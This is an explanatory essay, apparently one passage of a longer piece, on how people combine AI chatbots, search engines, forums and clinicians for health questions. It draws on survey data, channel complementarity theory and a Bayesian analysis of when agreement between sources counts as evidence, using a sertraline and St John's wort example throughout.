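# Using AI chatbots alongside search engines, patient forums and doctors for health information

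## Health questions, the places people take them, and where chatbots fit

Health information seeking means deliberately trying to find and use information about health to make sense of a symptom, learn about a condition or its treatments, or decide whether to see a doctor. Alon and Levkovich (2026) give roughly this definition in *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, a review of 27 studies, though the definition is older than the tools they review. People have long relied on a mixture of search engines, health websites, other patients and clinicians. Since late 2022, many have also used AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions in conversational prose. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue whatever the user types.

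### One question in four places

A woman who started sertraline, a common antidepressant, two months ago might want to know whether she can also take St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood that a friend recommends. Most adults could have a question like hers. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, found that 66% of US adults take a prescription medicine and that 31% take four or more.

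If she types the question into a search engine, she gets a list of pages and has to choose among them. The NHS, Britain's health service, has a page on combining sertraline with other things, *Cautions with other medicines*, which tells patients not to take St John's wort during treatment because it raises the risk of side effects. For other herbal remedies, the NHS says there is too little information to know whether they are safe with the drug. The American hospital group Mayo Clinic gives softer advice. It mentions a possible build-up of serotonin, a brain chemical that antidepressants like hers act on, and tells anyone taking the herb with an antidepressant to get a professional's supervision. NCCIH, the US government's centre for research on complementary medicine, describes the rise in serotonin with certain antidepressants as potentially life-threatening. *St. John's Wort*, a patient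 page from the New York cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering, describes a different problem, that the herb can make antidepressants less effective. A careful reader will probably conclude that she shouldn't take it, but she will have to work out for herself how "do not" and "get supervision" can both be answers to her question.

A patient forum, which researchers call an online health community, lets her ask other people instead of reading web pages. In October 2017 somebody asked almost exactly her question on the forums of Beyond Blue, an Australian mental-health charity. The thread, by Tommy Blogsing (2017), drew two replies. One member was not sure, but remembered that the herb had made them very drowsy and suggested asking a pharmacist. The other wrote that nobody recommends taking both and that any doctor or pharmacist would say the same. Neither gave a reference, but a reader can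 see that one reply is a person's memory and the other is a person's understanding of the rule.

Her doctor or pharmacist would most likely give the NHS's verdict in a sentence and then ask why she wants the herb. That question may be more useful than the verdict, since she might answer that the sertraline is not working. A clinician can look at her record and change her prescription. Clinicians seldom give references either, but she knows who they are and what training they have. The weakness is that she has to raise the subject. *Self-administered complementary and alternative methods of treating mental disorders among students* (2026), a survey in Wrocław, Poland, found that only 19.2% of those who treated mental problems with alternative methods consulted specialists such as psychiatrists or psychologists about them.

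A current chatbot would almost certainly tell her not to combine the two. Within seconds, it would explain the serotonin risk, list some warning signs and suggest asking the pharmacist, in a single answer tailored to her drug and how she phrased the question. She could then ask what happens if she has already taken one tablet, or if she stops the sertraline first. The reply would contain little that was not in the pages above, but she would not have had to read them, and she might not learn which of them, if any, it drew on.

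### Channels, sources and the trail behind a claim

Search engines, forums, clinicians and chatbots are channels, the routes by which health information reaches a person. A source is the author or document that a claim comes from. One channel can carry many sources. The search engine brought her pages from the NHS, Mayo Clinic and others, and it could have brought her the Beyond Blue thread too. One source can also appear more than once. Ireland's health service, the HSE, gives the same warning about St John's wort and sertraline as the NHS, in nearly the same words. According to a line at the foot of the HSE page, the NHS supplied the content and the HSE adapted it for Ireland, so the two pages she found count as one source.

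Triangulation means checking a claim by comparing what several sources say about it. She triangulates when she compares the NHS's advice with NCCIH's and then asks her pharmacist. To do this well, she needs to know each claim's provenance: who made it, when, on what evidence and with what interest. The foot of the HSE page, for example, gives the origin of the text and the dates of its last review (3 July 2024) and next review (3 July 2027). If a claim comes from a shop that sells the herb, the shop's interest in the answer is also part of the provenance.

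The sources behind a warning can go back decades. The evidence on this combination includes a 1998 letter to the editor of *American Family Physician*, in which a doctor describes a patient who had stopped an antidepressant similar to sertraline and started the herb with no apparent trouble. When she then took the antidepressant as well, she developed symptoms resembling a sedative overdose. The letter advises waiting two weeks between stopping the herb and restarting the drug. This is a single case, and a reader who knew that a warning rested on one case would weigh it differently from a warning based on trials. Hardly any patient will trace the sources back that far, but the open web at least gives them a place to start.

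### What "an AI answer" can mean

How much provenance she gets from an AI system depends on how the system produced its answer.

A chatbot may answer from its training alone, without consulting any document. It then composes the reply from patterns in its training text and has no record of which pages shaped a particular sentence. Its knowledge also stops at a cutoff date. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* that a model that lacks a revised guideline may present the old one as confidently as settled knowledge.

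A chatbot may instead use retrieval, which means it searches for documents first and writes its answer from what it finds, usually with links. The quality of the answer depends heavily on what it searches. Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, built a system that answered questions about herbs and supplements in cancer care from 26 articles in Memorial Sloan Kettering's own database. Reviewers who did not know which system had written each answer rated this one correct in 24 of 26 cases, against 16 of 26 for the best of nine general-purpose models working without the database. Those nine models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current chatbots. On completeness, the system did no better than the best of the nine. None of the 26 articles was about St John's wort, so the system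 would have had nothing to retrieve for the woman on sertraline.

Most consumer chatbots search the open web instead, where sources are more varied. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* (2025) reports a test of the three products on drug questions from Thailand. Copilot cited official advice from the NHS as well as Drugs.com and Pantip, a Thai discussion forum. ChatGPT and Gemini gave no references in that test, and all three products did poorly on herbal and dietary supplements. Both ChatGPT and Gemini can now search the web and link to pages, but whether a given reply is based on a search depends on the product, the settings and the question. A user who does not look for links may not notice whether the chatbot searched.

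The AI Overview is the AI-written summary that Google places above its ordinary search results. Users see it without going to a chatbot, and may not have wanted an AI answer. The ranked links remain below it, whereas a chatbot replaces them with a conversation. DeVerna and colleagues open with the experience of one of them, who was diagnosed with gallstones in an emergency room and told to "watch his diet". He searched for a gallstone diet and got a clear summary of one, with a Mayo Clinic article as its citation. The article had debunked that diet as ineffective and risky, but a reader would have had to open the link to find out.

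### How many people use each channel

American pollsters now ask about chatbots regularly, and their figures seem to conflict because their questions differ. In the same poll that counted prescriptions, KFF asked where people had sought health information or advice in the past year. Pew Research Center has run two surveys. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, asked how often people get health information from each of seven sources. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked whether people ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons. The polling company YouGov asked where people had turned first. KFF asked again in May 2026, this time about monthly use, and West Health (2026), working with Gallup, asked about the previous 30 days.

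| Survey and dates | Adults polled | What it counted | Health professionals | Search engines | AI tools | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever, for any of eight reasons | – | – | 34% | – |
| KFF, 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Past year | 80% | 68% | 32% | About the same as AI |
| Pasquini and colleagues, 20–26 October 2025 | 5,111 | At least sometimes | 85% | – | 22% | 36% |
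| KFF, 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | At least monthly | – | – | 29% | 31% |
| West Health, October–December 2025 | Over 5,500 | Past 30 days | – | – | One in four | – |
| YouGov, 15–17 July 2026 | 2,494 | First stop, last three months | 22% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

The largest difference is between using a channel at all and going to it first. A person can see a doctor, search the web and ask a chatbot in the same week, so the past-year shares add up to far more than 100%. Each person has only one first stop, so YouGov's shares add up to 100%. It is therefore consistent for a third of adults to have asked an AI tool in the past year and for 8% to start with one.

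The 22%, 32% and 34% in the AI column do not by themselves show growth, because the questions were worded differently. The 22% from October 2025 leaves out another 18% who said they got health information from chatbots "rarely". Including them brings the total to about 40%, more than the 34% who reported ever using chatbots for a listed reason eight months later. Wording therefore affects these figures at least as much as timing does. KFF's monthly figures do show a trend, from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, because KFF had asked about monthly use before. Even so, 29% monthly and 32% in a year, taken literally, would mean that nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about health during a year does so every month, which is hard to believe. Both polls have a sampling error of three points either way, and the later one may reflect some real growth.

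The use of AI and patient forums is harder to measure than the table suggests. KFF notes that many people who use a search engine now get an AI summary whether or not they want one, so some of the 68% who searched belong in the AI column too. Patient forums barely appear in the data. YouGov found that 2% go first to online forums or communities, while 66% in Pew's October 2025 survey get health information at least sometimes from people with a similar health issue. The Pew figure includes friends, relatives and colleagues, so the true reach of forums must lie somewhere between the two.

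Where people take health questions varies with age. Kikuchi and colleagues count 44% of adults under 30 as chatbot health users, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. In YouGov's data, 32% of baby boomers and older people went first to a health professional, compared with 11% of Gen Z. But for most people a chatbot is one source among several. In the October survey, 73% of adults get health information at least sometimes from three or more of the seven sources. People often use a chatbot to follow up on information from another source. In the June survey, 22% of adults used one to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor, and 20% to understand lab results.

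### What an assistant can do about other sources

A chatbot that answers the woman's question can use other sources of advice in three ways, and a single reply can combine them. It can cite, naming or linking the documents behind its claims so that she can open them. It can defer, leaving the decision to someone better placed and telling her so, for instance by referring her to her pharmacist. It can also reconcile, explaining where and why the sources differ. Here it would explain that Memorial Sloan Kettering and NCCIH do not contradict each other, because the herb can weaken some medicines and can also raise serotonin to dangerous levels when taken with others.

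The main objection to relying on chat answers is that they hide where information comes from. On a results page, a reader can see that one link leads to the NHS, another to a forum and a third to a shop. A chat answer can merge all of them into one paragraph, leaving the reader no separate sources to compare. Alon and Levkovich say that provenance and triangulation become less visible unless the system makes its sourcing easy to inspect. The October survey suggests why people might mind. In it, 75% of adults said it was extremely or very important that those who give them health information have relevant medical training, 73% said the same of openness about conflicts of interest, and 51% of personal experience with the health issue. A chat answer without sources gives readers none of these details about who is providing the information.

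## Why people use several health sources, and what each one adds

Communication researchers most often use channel complementarity theory, which Mohan Dutta-Bergman proposed in 2004, to explain why people who have found health information in one place look for it in another. The theory holds that people interested in a subject follow it through several media, so a new medium adds to the old ones rather than replacing them. Someone who cares about politics, for example, reads about it in the newspaper, watches political news on television and visits political websites. Many of Dutta-Bergman's colleagues at the time expected the internet to displace newspapers and television because people would spend their time online instead. *The Mediated Role of Credibility on Information Sources and Patient Awareness* (Roth-Cohen, Levy and Zigdon, 2021) draws the same contrast between complementing and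 displacing in a study of how chronically ill Israelis learn about their rights as patients.

### What "complementary" means in the theory

Dutta-Bergman, now publishing as Dutta, restated the theory in *Trust Ecologies and Channel Complementarity for Information Seeking in Cancer Prevention* (Lee, Dutta and colleagues, 2018). According to the paper, people choose a source for the functions it serves, and those who use one source for a particular function also use others that serve the same function.

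In the theory, two channels are complementary when people who use one are more likely to use the other. Suppose 100 people read about health online and 100 do not. If 60 of the online readers also watch health programmes on television, and only 30 of the others do, the web and television are complementary. If the figures were reversed, the web would be displacing television. In ordinary English, "complementary" means that each supplies what the other lacks, which the theory does not claim. The 60 viewers may have learned nothing from television that they had not already read.

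Dutta-Bergman's best-known evidence comes from the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The Mediating Role of Hesitancy in the Associations Between Mental Disorders* recounts his observation that people who exchanged support with family and friends by telephone were also more likely to do so over the internet. They went online because they wanted to talk to the people close to them by whatever means they could, not because the telephone had failed them.

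The two meanings lead to different predictions about the woman on sertraline who is wondering about St John's wort. Suppose she searches the web because she doesn't want anyone to know she takes an antidepressant. If people combined sources to fill gaps, she would go to a pharmacist next to have her prescription checked, which she can't do on a web page. The theory, at least as researchers apply it to health, predicts that she is more likely to go to another place where nobody knows her, such as a patient forum.

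The theory has held up in other countries, though with exceptions. FORRT's *Complementarity in Consumption of News Types Across Traditional and New Media*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one replication of a founding paper on the theory, with a mixed outcome. Dutta was one of the replication's two authors. Among internet users in India, those who got health information online were also more likely to get it from most other channels, but not from newspapers or family members. In China, a national survey that counted search engines, social media and health apps separately also found that use of old and new media mostly went together, though search engines appeared to displace newspapers and magazines. A survey that asked only about "the internet" would have missed this exception.

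Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Classification of the Use of Online Health Information Channels*, asked 542 internet users in Beijing how often they got health information from each of 13 online channels. Based on the answers, the researchers sorted the channels into three groups, which they named searching, browsing and scanning. The searching group consisted of search engines, online encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites, where people look for answers to a specific question. Worry about one's own health and a felt need for more knowledge were associated with heavier use of this group, whereas the expectations of family and friends were associated with browsing health accounts and coming across health news by accident.

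The grouping fits the theory, since the channels in each group serve similar purposes. But Zhang and colleagues also point out that Chinese search engines often put encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites at the top of their results. People may therefore use these channels together because one leads to another, not because the same motive leads them to each. The same doubt applies to any survey of joint use. For example, someone who searches Google and reads the AI Overview above the results has used two channels without choosing each one separately.

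### Four characteristics that might explain the combinations

The theory that people combine health sources that serve the same function is too loose to predict which ones they will combine, because every health source can be said to inform people about health. *Information Sources and the Health Information-Seeking Process* (Ruppel and Rains, 2012) made the theory more specific with four characteristics on which sources differ. Access to medical expertise is whether the source puts people in touch with medical knowledge, and tailorability is whether they can get information that fits their situation. Anonymity is whether they can ask without revealing who they are, and convenience is how easily they can reach the source. If the theory is right, people who use a source with one of these characteristics should tend to use other sources that share it.

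Two researchers analysed 3,392 people's answers to the 2007–2008 Health Information National Trends Survey, which the US National Cancer Institute runs. People combined sources on the basis of how well the sources could be tailored to them and how much anonymity they offered. Medical expertise and convenience did not have the same overall effect. The likelihood of combining sources on the basis of any of these four characteristics also changed during a search, so those that matter to someone at the start may matter more or less later.

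Rains and Ruppel returned to the question in *Channel Complementarity Theory and the Health Information-Seeking Process* (2016), concluding that two further studies together offer "some evidence" for all four characteristics. Tailorability and anonymity therefore have firmer support, because both papers found evidence for them, while only the later paper supports medical expertise and convenience. People may still care a great deal about expertise despite the 2012 result, since someone who gets it from one doctor may see no reason to look for a second source of it.

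Trust may also limit which channels people combine. Lee and colleagues analysed two national surveys in Singapore, including only people who had looked for cancer information but had not had cancer themselves. The 273 people in the earlier survey rated their trust in six channels from 1 to 4. Doctors scored much higher than the rest, at 3.59, followed by the internet and newspapers or magazines at 2.88 each, with radio last at 2.59. People who trusted one channel more usually trusted others more too. The correlation between trust in newspapers and trust in doctors, for example, was 0.36 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But trust in the internet had no significant correlation with trust in doctors, or with trust in family and friends.

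The correlations suggest that a person's trust in her doctor does little to predict whether she will believe what she reads online. Lee and colleagues take them to mean that people are trapped in "trust ecologies" that keep them from using a wider range of channels. That is a strong conclusion to draw from trust ratings, because people often use sources they do not much trust.

### Search engines, forums and clinicians compared

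The four characteristics are also useful for comparing the channels with one another and with a chatbot. The last column lists the most typical problem with each.

| Channel | Medical expertise | Tailorability | Anonymity | Convenience | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Varies by page; the reader has to pick | Low; most pages address everyone with the condition | High towards other people, lower towards the search company | High, at any hour | Serious but unlikely explanations take up too much attention |
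| Patient forum | Low; members offer experience | Medium; members answer one person's question | High under a made-up name | Depends on who replies, and when | What worked for one member does not apply to another |
| Clinician | High | High; can examine her and read her record | None | Low; needs an appointment | The question never comes up |
| Chatbot | Draws on medical text; no clinician stands behind the answer | High, within what the user has told it | High towards other people, lower towards the company | High, at any hour | A fluent answer misses a fact that the user did not mention |

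*Explaining Online Information Seeking Behaviors in People With Different Health Statuses*, a paper on a German survey, lists what the internet offers that other channels do not: round-the-clock access to extensive and recent information, freedom to search for exactly what one wants, and anonymity for sensitive subjects. Search engines provide most of these advantages, but they match pages to the words a reader typed without estimating how likely she is to have the illnesses those pages describe. Headaches are common and brain tumours are rare, but many pages discuss them together, so someone who searches for a headache may find pages about tumours.

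*Cyberchondria*, by Microsoft researchers White and Horvitz (2009), examined how reading about common symptoms on the web can lead to an unfounded escalation of worry. They analysed a large set of search logs over time and surveyed 515 people about their health searches. Searches that began with ordinary symptoms could move on to rare and serious conditions, and the worry could outlast the search and interrupt what people were doing later. The logs could not show whether the worry was justified, and a few of the people whose searches escalated will have been right to worry. Escalation was associated with alarming terms on the pages people visited, their own tendency to fear the worst, and how much medical content they viewed, so reading more pages does not necessarily relieve unfounded worry.

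False posts, people's main worry about patient forums, were rare on at least one large mailing list. In *Accuracy and self correction of information received from an internet breast cancer list* (*BMJ*, 2006), Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam checked 4,600 messages posted to a breast cancer mailing list in the first four months of 2005. They judged ten false or misleading, about one in 460. Other members corrected seven of the ten, in four and a half hours on average and never more than about nine. The other three went uncorrected, and anyone who read one of the seven before it was corrected may not have seen the correction.

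The result depends on there being enough knowledgeable readers to notice a mistake. A busy list for a single common cancer has them, but if one of the two replies in the Beyond Blue thread had been wrong, there might have been nobody to point it out. Accurate posts can also be bad advice for a particular reader. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Chatbot for Diabetes Management*, interviewed 24 Korean adults with diabetes about where they get information. One had learned a lot about managing blood sugar from online communities but could not always tell whether a member's method would work for everyone. An accuracy check like the one on the breast cancer list would not catch this problem, because the post may be a true account of its writer's experience.

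Clinicians have the expertise and, usually, the patient's record, but they have little time, and patients may not want to use it on a question that seems minor or embarrassing. Patients with diabetes in South Korea typically see their clinicians every two to six months. Among those Jeon and colleagues interviewed, some got nervous and forgot what they had meant to ask, one mentioned the other patients waiting, and another found some questions awkward to raise face to face. Yet they wanted to leave lab results, insulin doses and changes of medicine to the doctor, one of them because the doctor had all their blood sugar records and medication history. Patients seem to have a fair idea of what clinicians do best, but they keep smaller questions to themselves, and a question about a herb bought without a prescription can easily seem small.

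### Where a chatbot fits

A chatbot is most like a search engine in its anonymity and convenience, but closer to a clinician in its ability to tailor information to the user. If people do combine similar sources, most will add chatbots to web searches and forums, because chatbots have the least in common overall with a visit to the doctor.

Convenience is the easiest of the four to establish. In Alon and Levkovich's review, speed or easy access drew people to AI tools in eight of 27 studies, and answers that were easier to understand drew them in 11. The diabetes patients said much the same about the chatbot they tried, which retrieved information from three vetted diabetes collections. One complained that search portals return a long list that takes time to go through, whereas the chatbot simply answered.

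Five of the studies in Alon and Levkovich's review reported some kind of emotional comfort, such as feeling less embarrassed about sensitive subjects or being able to stay anonymous, while four reported worries about privacy. Both reactions make sense, because a person can keep a question private from other people but not from the company that runs the chatbot. A woman who asks a chatbot about her antidepressant avoids the pharmacist's reaction, but she may be typing the question into an account with her name on it. A search company can also hold a record of what she looks up, but people tend to disclose more in a conversation because the answers improve with each detail.

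A chatbot can seem better at tailoring its answers than it is. Unlike a web page or forum archive, it can adjust its answer to whatever the user types, but it relies on what she has told it or connected it to, and she may not know which details matter. In the study by Jeon and colleagues, four family doctors read patients' conversations with a chatbot and found its answers generally sound. However, it often recommended a protein-rich diet, which is reasonable for many people with diabetes but risky for those with kidney disease. A doctor would have seen the kidney disease in the record, or asked. Another specialist worried about an elderly patient being told repeatedly that an average blood sugar level of 6.5 is normal, when the right target depends on age. The system ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and newer chatbots are better at asking for the information they need. They still cannot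 take into account a condition that nobody has mentioned and that the patient may not know she has.

Chatbots are hardest to classify by medical expertise. Someone who asks one about St John's wort gets information that came indirectly from pharmacologists and doctors, and it may be more accurate than what a friend would tell her. But no clinician has looked at her question or is responsible for the reply. Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, report that almost two-thirds of the 27 people they observed liked to be involved in the search, to check things for themselves, or at least to know that a person had played some part in producing the information. One participant pointed out that the AI had run no tests and done no studies and "did not earn a PhD". The NHS page on sertraline has no qualifications either,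 but readers can recognise the organisation behind it.

### How people fit chatbots in with the rest

*Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (Mendel, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the best early picture of the order in which people use these channels. It reports a February 2024 survey of 2,002 Americans on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Of these, 1,913 had used search engines for health questions and 642, about a third, had used large language models. Only 89 respondents had not used search engines for this purpose, so at least 86% of the model users had used both. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems that the two sources complement each other, because when nearly everybody uses search engines, nearly all users of any other channel will use them too, whatever their reasons.

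The follow-up survey asked 281 people who used both tools for health where they turned first, and 62% said a search engine and 14% a language model. The researchers rank language models second, but they count a doctor's appointment, a call to the doctor and a message to the doctor as three separate answers. Together those come to 18%, so even among people who already used chatbots for health, slightly more went first to their doctor than to a chatbot. The survey dates from early 2024, and its sample was probably more comfortable with technology than the general public. In July 2026, YouGov found that 8% of all adults went first to AI. That is likely to be a rise, since 14% of the third who used language models in the earlier survey would have been under 5% of everyone.

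These people also took much the same questions to both tools. Of the 281, 239 used search engines to ask about symptoms and 227 used language models, and the numbers were similarly close for treatments, diagnoses, test results and preventive care. The numbers differed clearly only for administrative questions, for which 112 used search engines and 60 used language models. This fits the theory's description of two channels serving the same functions for the same people, but the researchers had picked these people because they used both.

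In a study by Mendel and colleagues, people rated language models less useful for health questions than search engines, but also less biased and less favourable to advertisers. They trusted the two about equally, and the language models' answers left them with fewer negative feelings. That last difference is relevant to White and Horvitz's work on escalating worry, because a chatbot can say that a headache is usually nothing serious before it mentions tumours, while a results page cannot order information that way. But the study measured how people felt, not whether those feelings were justified, and false reassurance is worse than fear for someone with a dangerous symptom.

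Wardle and her colleagues watched people search for health information instead of asking them to recall past searches. In the summer and autumn of 2024, 27 people aged 19 to 80 on the east coast of the United States searched while saying aloud what they were doing and why. Everyone looked into whether St John's wort works for depression, which the researchers picked because the evidence is unsettled, and then into a question of their own. Their own questions ranged from a jellyfish sting to whether to take statins. They used Google, then ChatGPT (mostly version 3.5, already an old model) and then Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

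The researchers call participants' use of several sources "mix-and-match". Most participants described ChatGPT as a starting point, a quick summary that gave them keywords or better questions to take to Google. One said they would usually google ChatGPT's answers because it was sometimes very accurate and sometimes very wrong. None of those who commented on Google's AI Overviews relied only on them, and five said they skipped them. The more serious the question, the more likely people were to say they would check the answer somewhere else. For St John's wort, one participant planned to click on a result or two and then look for a forum such as Reddit, where real people seemed to be talking about it.

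People's opinions of a tool did not determine whether they would use it. Of the 27 participants, 23 liked something about ChatGPT's format or speed, and two-thirds were concerned that it did not cite sources. Fifteen still used the AI tools' answers when these pointed to something they could look into further. Wardle and colleagues conclude that usefulness can outweigh trust, especially for people who plan to check the information later. However, participants who told a researcher they would check may not actually do so, and being watched may have made some more careful than they are at home.

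About half the participants gave familiarity as a reason for trusting an answer. One trusted ChatGPT because it was "echoing what I saw already". The study's design made this reaction likely, since participants had asked Google the same question a few minutes earlier. But plenty of people do use a chatbot after a search, and whether agreement between the two is worth anything depends on where the answers came from. The complaint about missing citations quickly became dated. ChatGPT and the AI Overviews both began linking to sources around that time, and the researchers expect that interviews done today would be very different on that point.

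The 27 studies that Alon and Levkovich reviewed had similar findings to these two. People mostly used chatbots in addition to search engines and official sources. They turned to chatbots early on, to make sense of a symptom or a term, and to clinicians or trusted websites when more was at stake. The evidence is weaker than its consistency suggests, because 19 of the 27 studies measured whether people intended or were willing to use AI tools, and only 13 measured whether they did.

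Some people may also be replacing older sources with chatbots. *Switching intention toward conversational AI for health information seeking* cites research in which people formed intentions to move from older health platforms to generative AI, and other work on people migrating to it from question-and-answer communities. These findings can be consistent with the surveys, because researchers usually measure whether sources complement each other by comparing different people at one time, while displacement is a change in one person's habits over time. Heavy chatbot users could search the web more than other people do and still search it much less than they did last year. A survey that reaches each person once would detect only the first pattern. Researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly to find out whether forums and websites are losing the visitors that chatbots gain.

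### Whether people who combine sources do better

The theory describes what people do, so it doesn't by itself show that they should use several sources, even though most people do and checking one against another seems prudent. Most of its tests use one-time surveys that measure which sources people use together, not whether they ended up with the right answer.

It is hard to tell whether using more sources teaches people more. If the theory is right that one underlying interest drives people to many sources, then those who use many are more interested in health to begin with, and would probably know more even if the additional sources taught them nothing. They may differ in other ways too. For *Getting a Second Opinion* (2014), Chen, Lee and colleagues posted questionnaires to 15,000 households in Austin, Texas, in late 2010 and got 1,701 back, a response rate of 11%. On average, people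 used about two of five types of source, and 31% relied on just one. Those who knew people in a wider range of occupations, from janitor to chief executive, used more types of source and were less likely to depend on the internet alone. People with internet access also used more types. Somebody with a friend who is a nurse may make better decisions because she can ask the nurse, but a survey would make it look as if she did so because she used many sources.

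Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which information from other people and information from the media each had its own positive effect on health behaviour, so someone who gets both could gain from both. But judging whether two medicines are safe together is different from taking up exercise after a television programme and a talk with a friend, because another source can as easily introduce or confirm a mistake as correct one. Testing whether combining sources improves such judgements would require experiments that assign some people to use one source and others to use two. Alon and Levkovich found only two experiments of any kind among their 27 studies of AI tools, and only one study that reported what people did afterwards, such as asking for a referral or taking a medicine.

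The theory is better at predicting which source a person will use next than at showing which one she should use. Someone who chose her first source because it was anonymous and quick will tend to choose her second for the same reasons, and chatbots make such a source easier to find. The woman on sertraline could search the web, read a forum thread and ask a chatbot in a quarter of an hour, and might find advice in all three not to take St John's wort. None of that advice would take into account the migraine drug she had just started, which also raises serotonin, unless she mentioned it. Her pharmacist could see the new drug on the screen, but she would have to give her name, which the other sources don't require.

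## When agreement between sources counts as evidence

Three sources that all advise against taking St John's wort with sertraline make a stronger case than one if they reached that advice separately. Two people who work out an answer separately will usually go wrong in different ways, so if they arrive at the same answer, it is probably right. If one of them got it from the other, they would agree even if it was wrong.

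### Followers and rumours

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson who hears two experts disagree should side with the one who has more supporters. He gives two cases in which the numbers mislead. In the first, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as accurate as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from a follower. In the second, people pass on a rumour without checking it, so hearing it from a second, third and fourth person adds no evidence.

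Goldman's test is whether the additional person would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. Someone can fail it without agreeing with everything another person says. A man who repeats 40% of his neighbour's opinions, and is just as likely to repeat a false one as a true one, is no use as a check on them. Goldman calls him a "non-discriminating reflector".

Agreement counts as evidence when people reach a claim independently, such as two eyewitnesses to the same event or two scientists running separate experiments. It also counts when someone listens to another person's reasons, looks for objections, and accepts the claim only if the objections fail. A pharmacist may have learned the warning about St John's wort from the NHS, but if he has considered whether it applies to this patient's dose and other medicines, his agreement adds some evidence beyond the NHS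 page.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that the principle behind Goldman's cases is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One plausible exception is a copier who, unlike Goldman's followers and rumour-spreaders, chooses carefully whom to copy. If a nurse compares several websites on drug interactions and then repeats what she reads on the one she judges best, her repetition is some evidence that the website is good.

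### What two sources are worth in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a second source adds. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so an 80% probability means odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

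Suppose the woman on sertraline wants to know whether a certain cough medicine is safe for her. She has no idea beforehand, so her odds that it's safe are 1 to 1. A website that gets such questions right 80% of the time lists the medicine as safe. The probability of that listing is 0.8 if the medicine is safe and 0.2 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Her odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

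She then finds a blogger, also right 80% of the time, who agrees that it is safe. If he worked it out alone, the ratio is 4 again and her odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If he always copies the website, he would have agreed whether or not the medicine is safe, so the ratio is 1 and she stays at 80%. If he copies half the time and otherwise judges for himself, he will agree with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 when the medicine is safe and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 when it is not. The ratio is then 1.5, and her odds are 6 to 1, or about 86%.

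Finally, she asks her pharmacist, who is right 90% of the time and says the medicine isn't safe. The probability of this answer is 0.1 if the medicine is safe and 0.9 if it isn't, so the answer divides her odds that it is safe by nine.

| How the blogger works | Likelihood ratio of his agreement | Chance that it is safe, after website and blogger | Chance that it is safe, after the pharmacist disagrees |
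|---|---|---|---|
| Judges for himself | 4 | 94% | 64% |
| Copies half the time | 1.5 | 86% | 40% |
| Always copies | 1 | 80% | 31% |

Given the same three opinions, the medicine is probably safe if the blogger judges for himself, and probably unsafe if he copies half the time or more. Safe and unsafe are equally likely when he copies about 22% of the time. She can't tell from the wording of his post whether he copied, so she needs to find out where he got his information. Even a 64% chance that the medicine is safe would be a poor reason to take it against a pharmacist's advice, because a drug interaction may be much more serious than a cough.

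These percentages depend on her starting at 50%. If she had started at 20%, the website and an independent blogger would have brought her only to 80%, and the website and a copier only to 50%. The example also assumes that each source is as accurate about safe medicines as about unsafe ones, that the blogger copies the website whether or not it is right, and that the pharmacist relies on neither. People rarely know how accurate their sources are, but with other figures it would still be true that the more the blogger copies, the less his agreement counts as evidence.

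### When there are more than two possible answers

Agreement is weakest as evidence on yes/no questions, because two mistaken sources must give the same wrong answer. If the question is which of ten doses is correct, independent mistakes will seldom coincide. If all ten doses are equally likely beforehand, each source is right 80% of the time, and mistakes fall evenly on the other nine, then one source makes its dose 80% likely, and a second independent source that names the same dose takes it above 99%. The dose ends up more credible than the safety of the cough medicine, which reached 94%, even though the dose started at 10% and the medicine's safety at 50%. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in the chapter *Testimony*, analyse this effect as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses can make an unlikely report more credible than a likely one.

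This advantage disappears if mistakes tend to fall on the same wrong answer. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises Bovens and Hartmann for modelling an unreliable source as one that answers at random. Many unreliable sources lean in one direction. Two shops that sell St John's wort, for example, will both be inclined to call it safe. Bovens and Hartmann had challenged the traditional view that varied evidence supports a claim better than uniform evidence, but Claveau shows that the view holds again once unreliable sources are biased. It therefore matters whether chatbots tend to give the same wrong answer or different ones.

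### A chatbot and a search engine that use the same pages

Someone who reads the NHS page on sertraline and then asks a chatbot that searches the web may get the same page back in different words. If the chatbot worked from the page she has just read, its agreement shows that it summarised the page correctly. It may also be mild evidence in favour of the page, since the chatbot's search picked it out from others, but it is a long way from a second opinion. (AI answers and search results do not always draw on the same pages, as the next section describes.)

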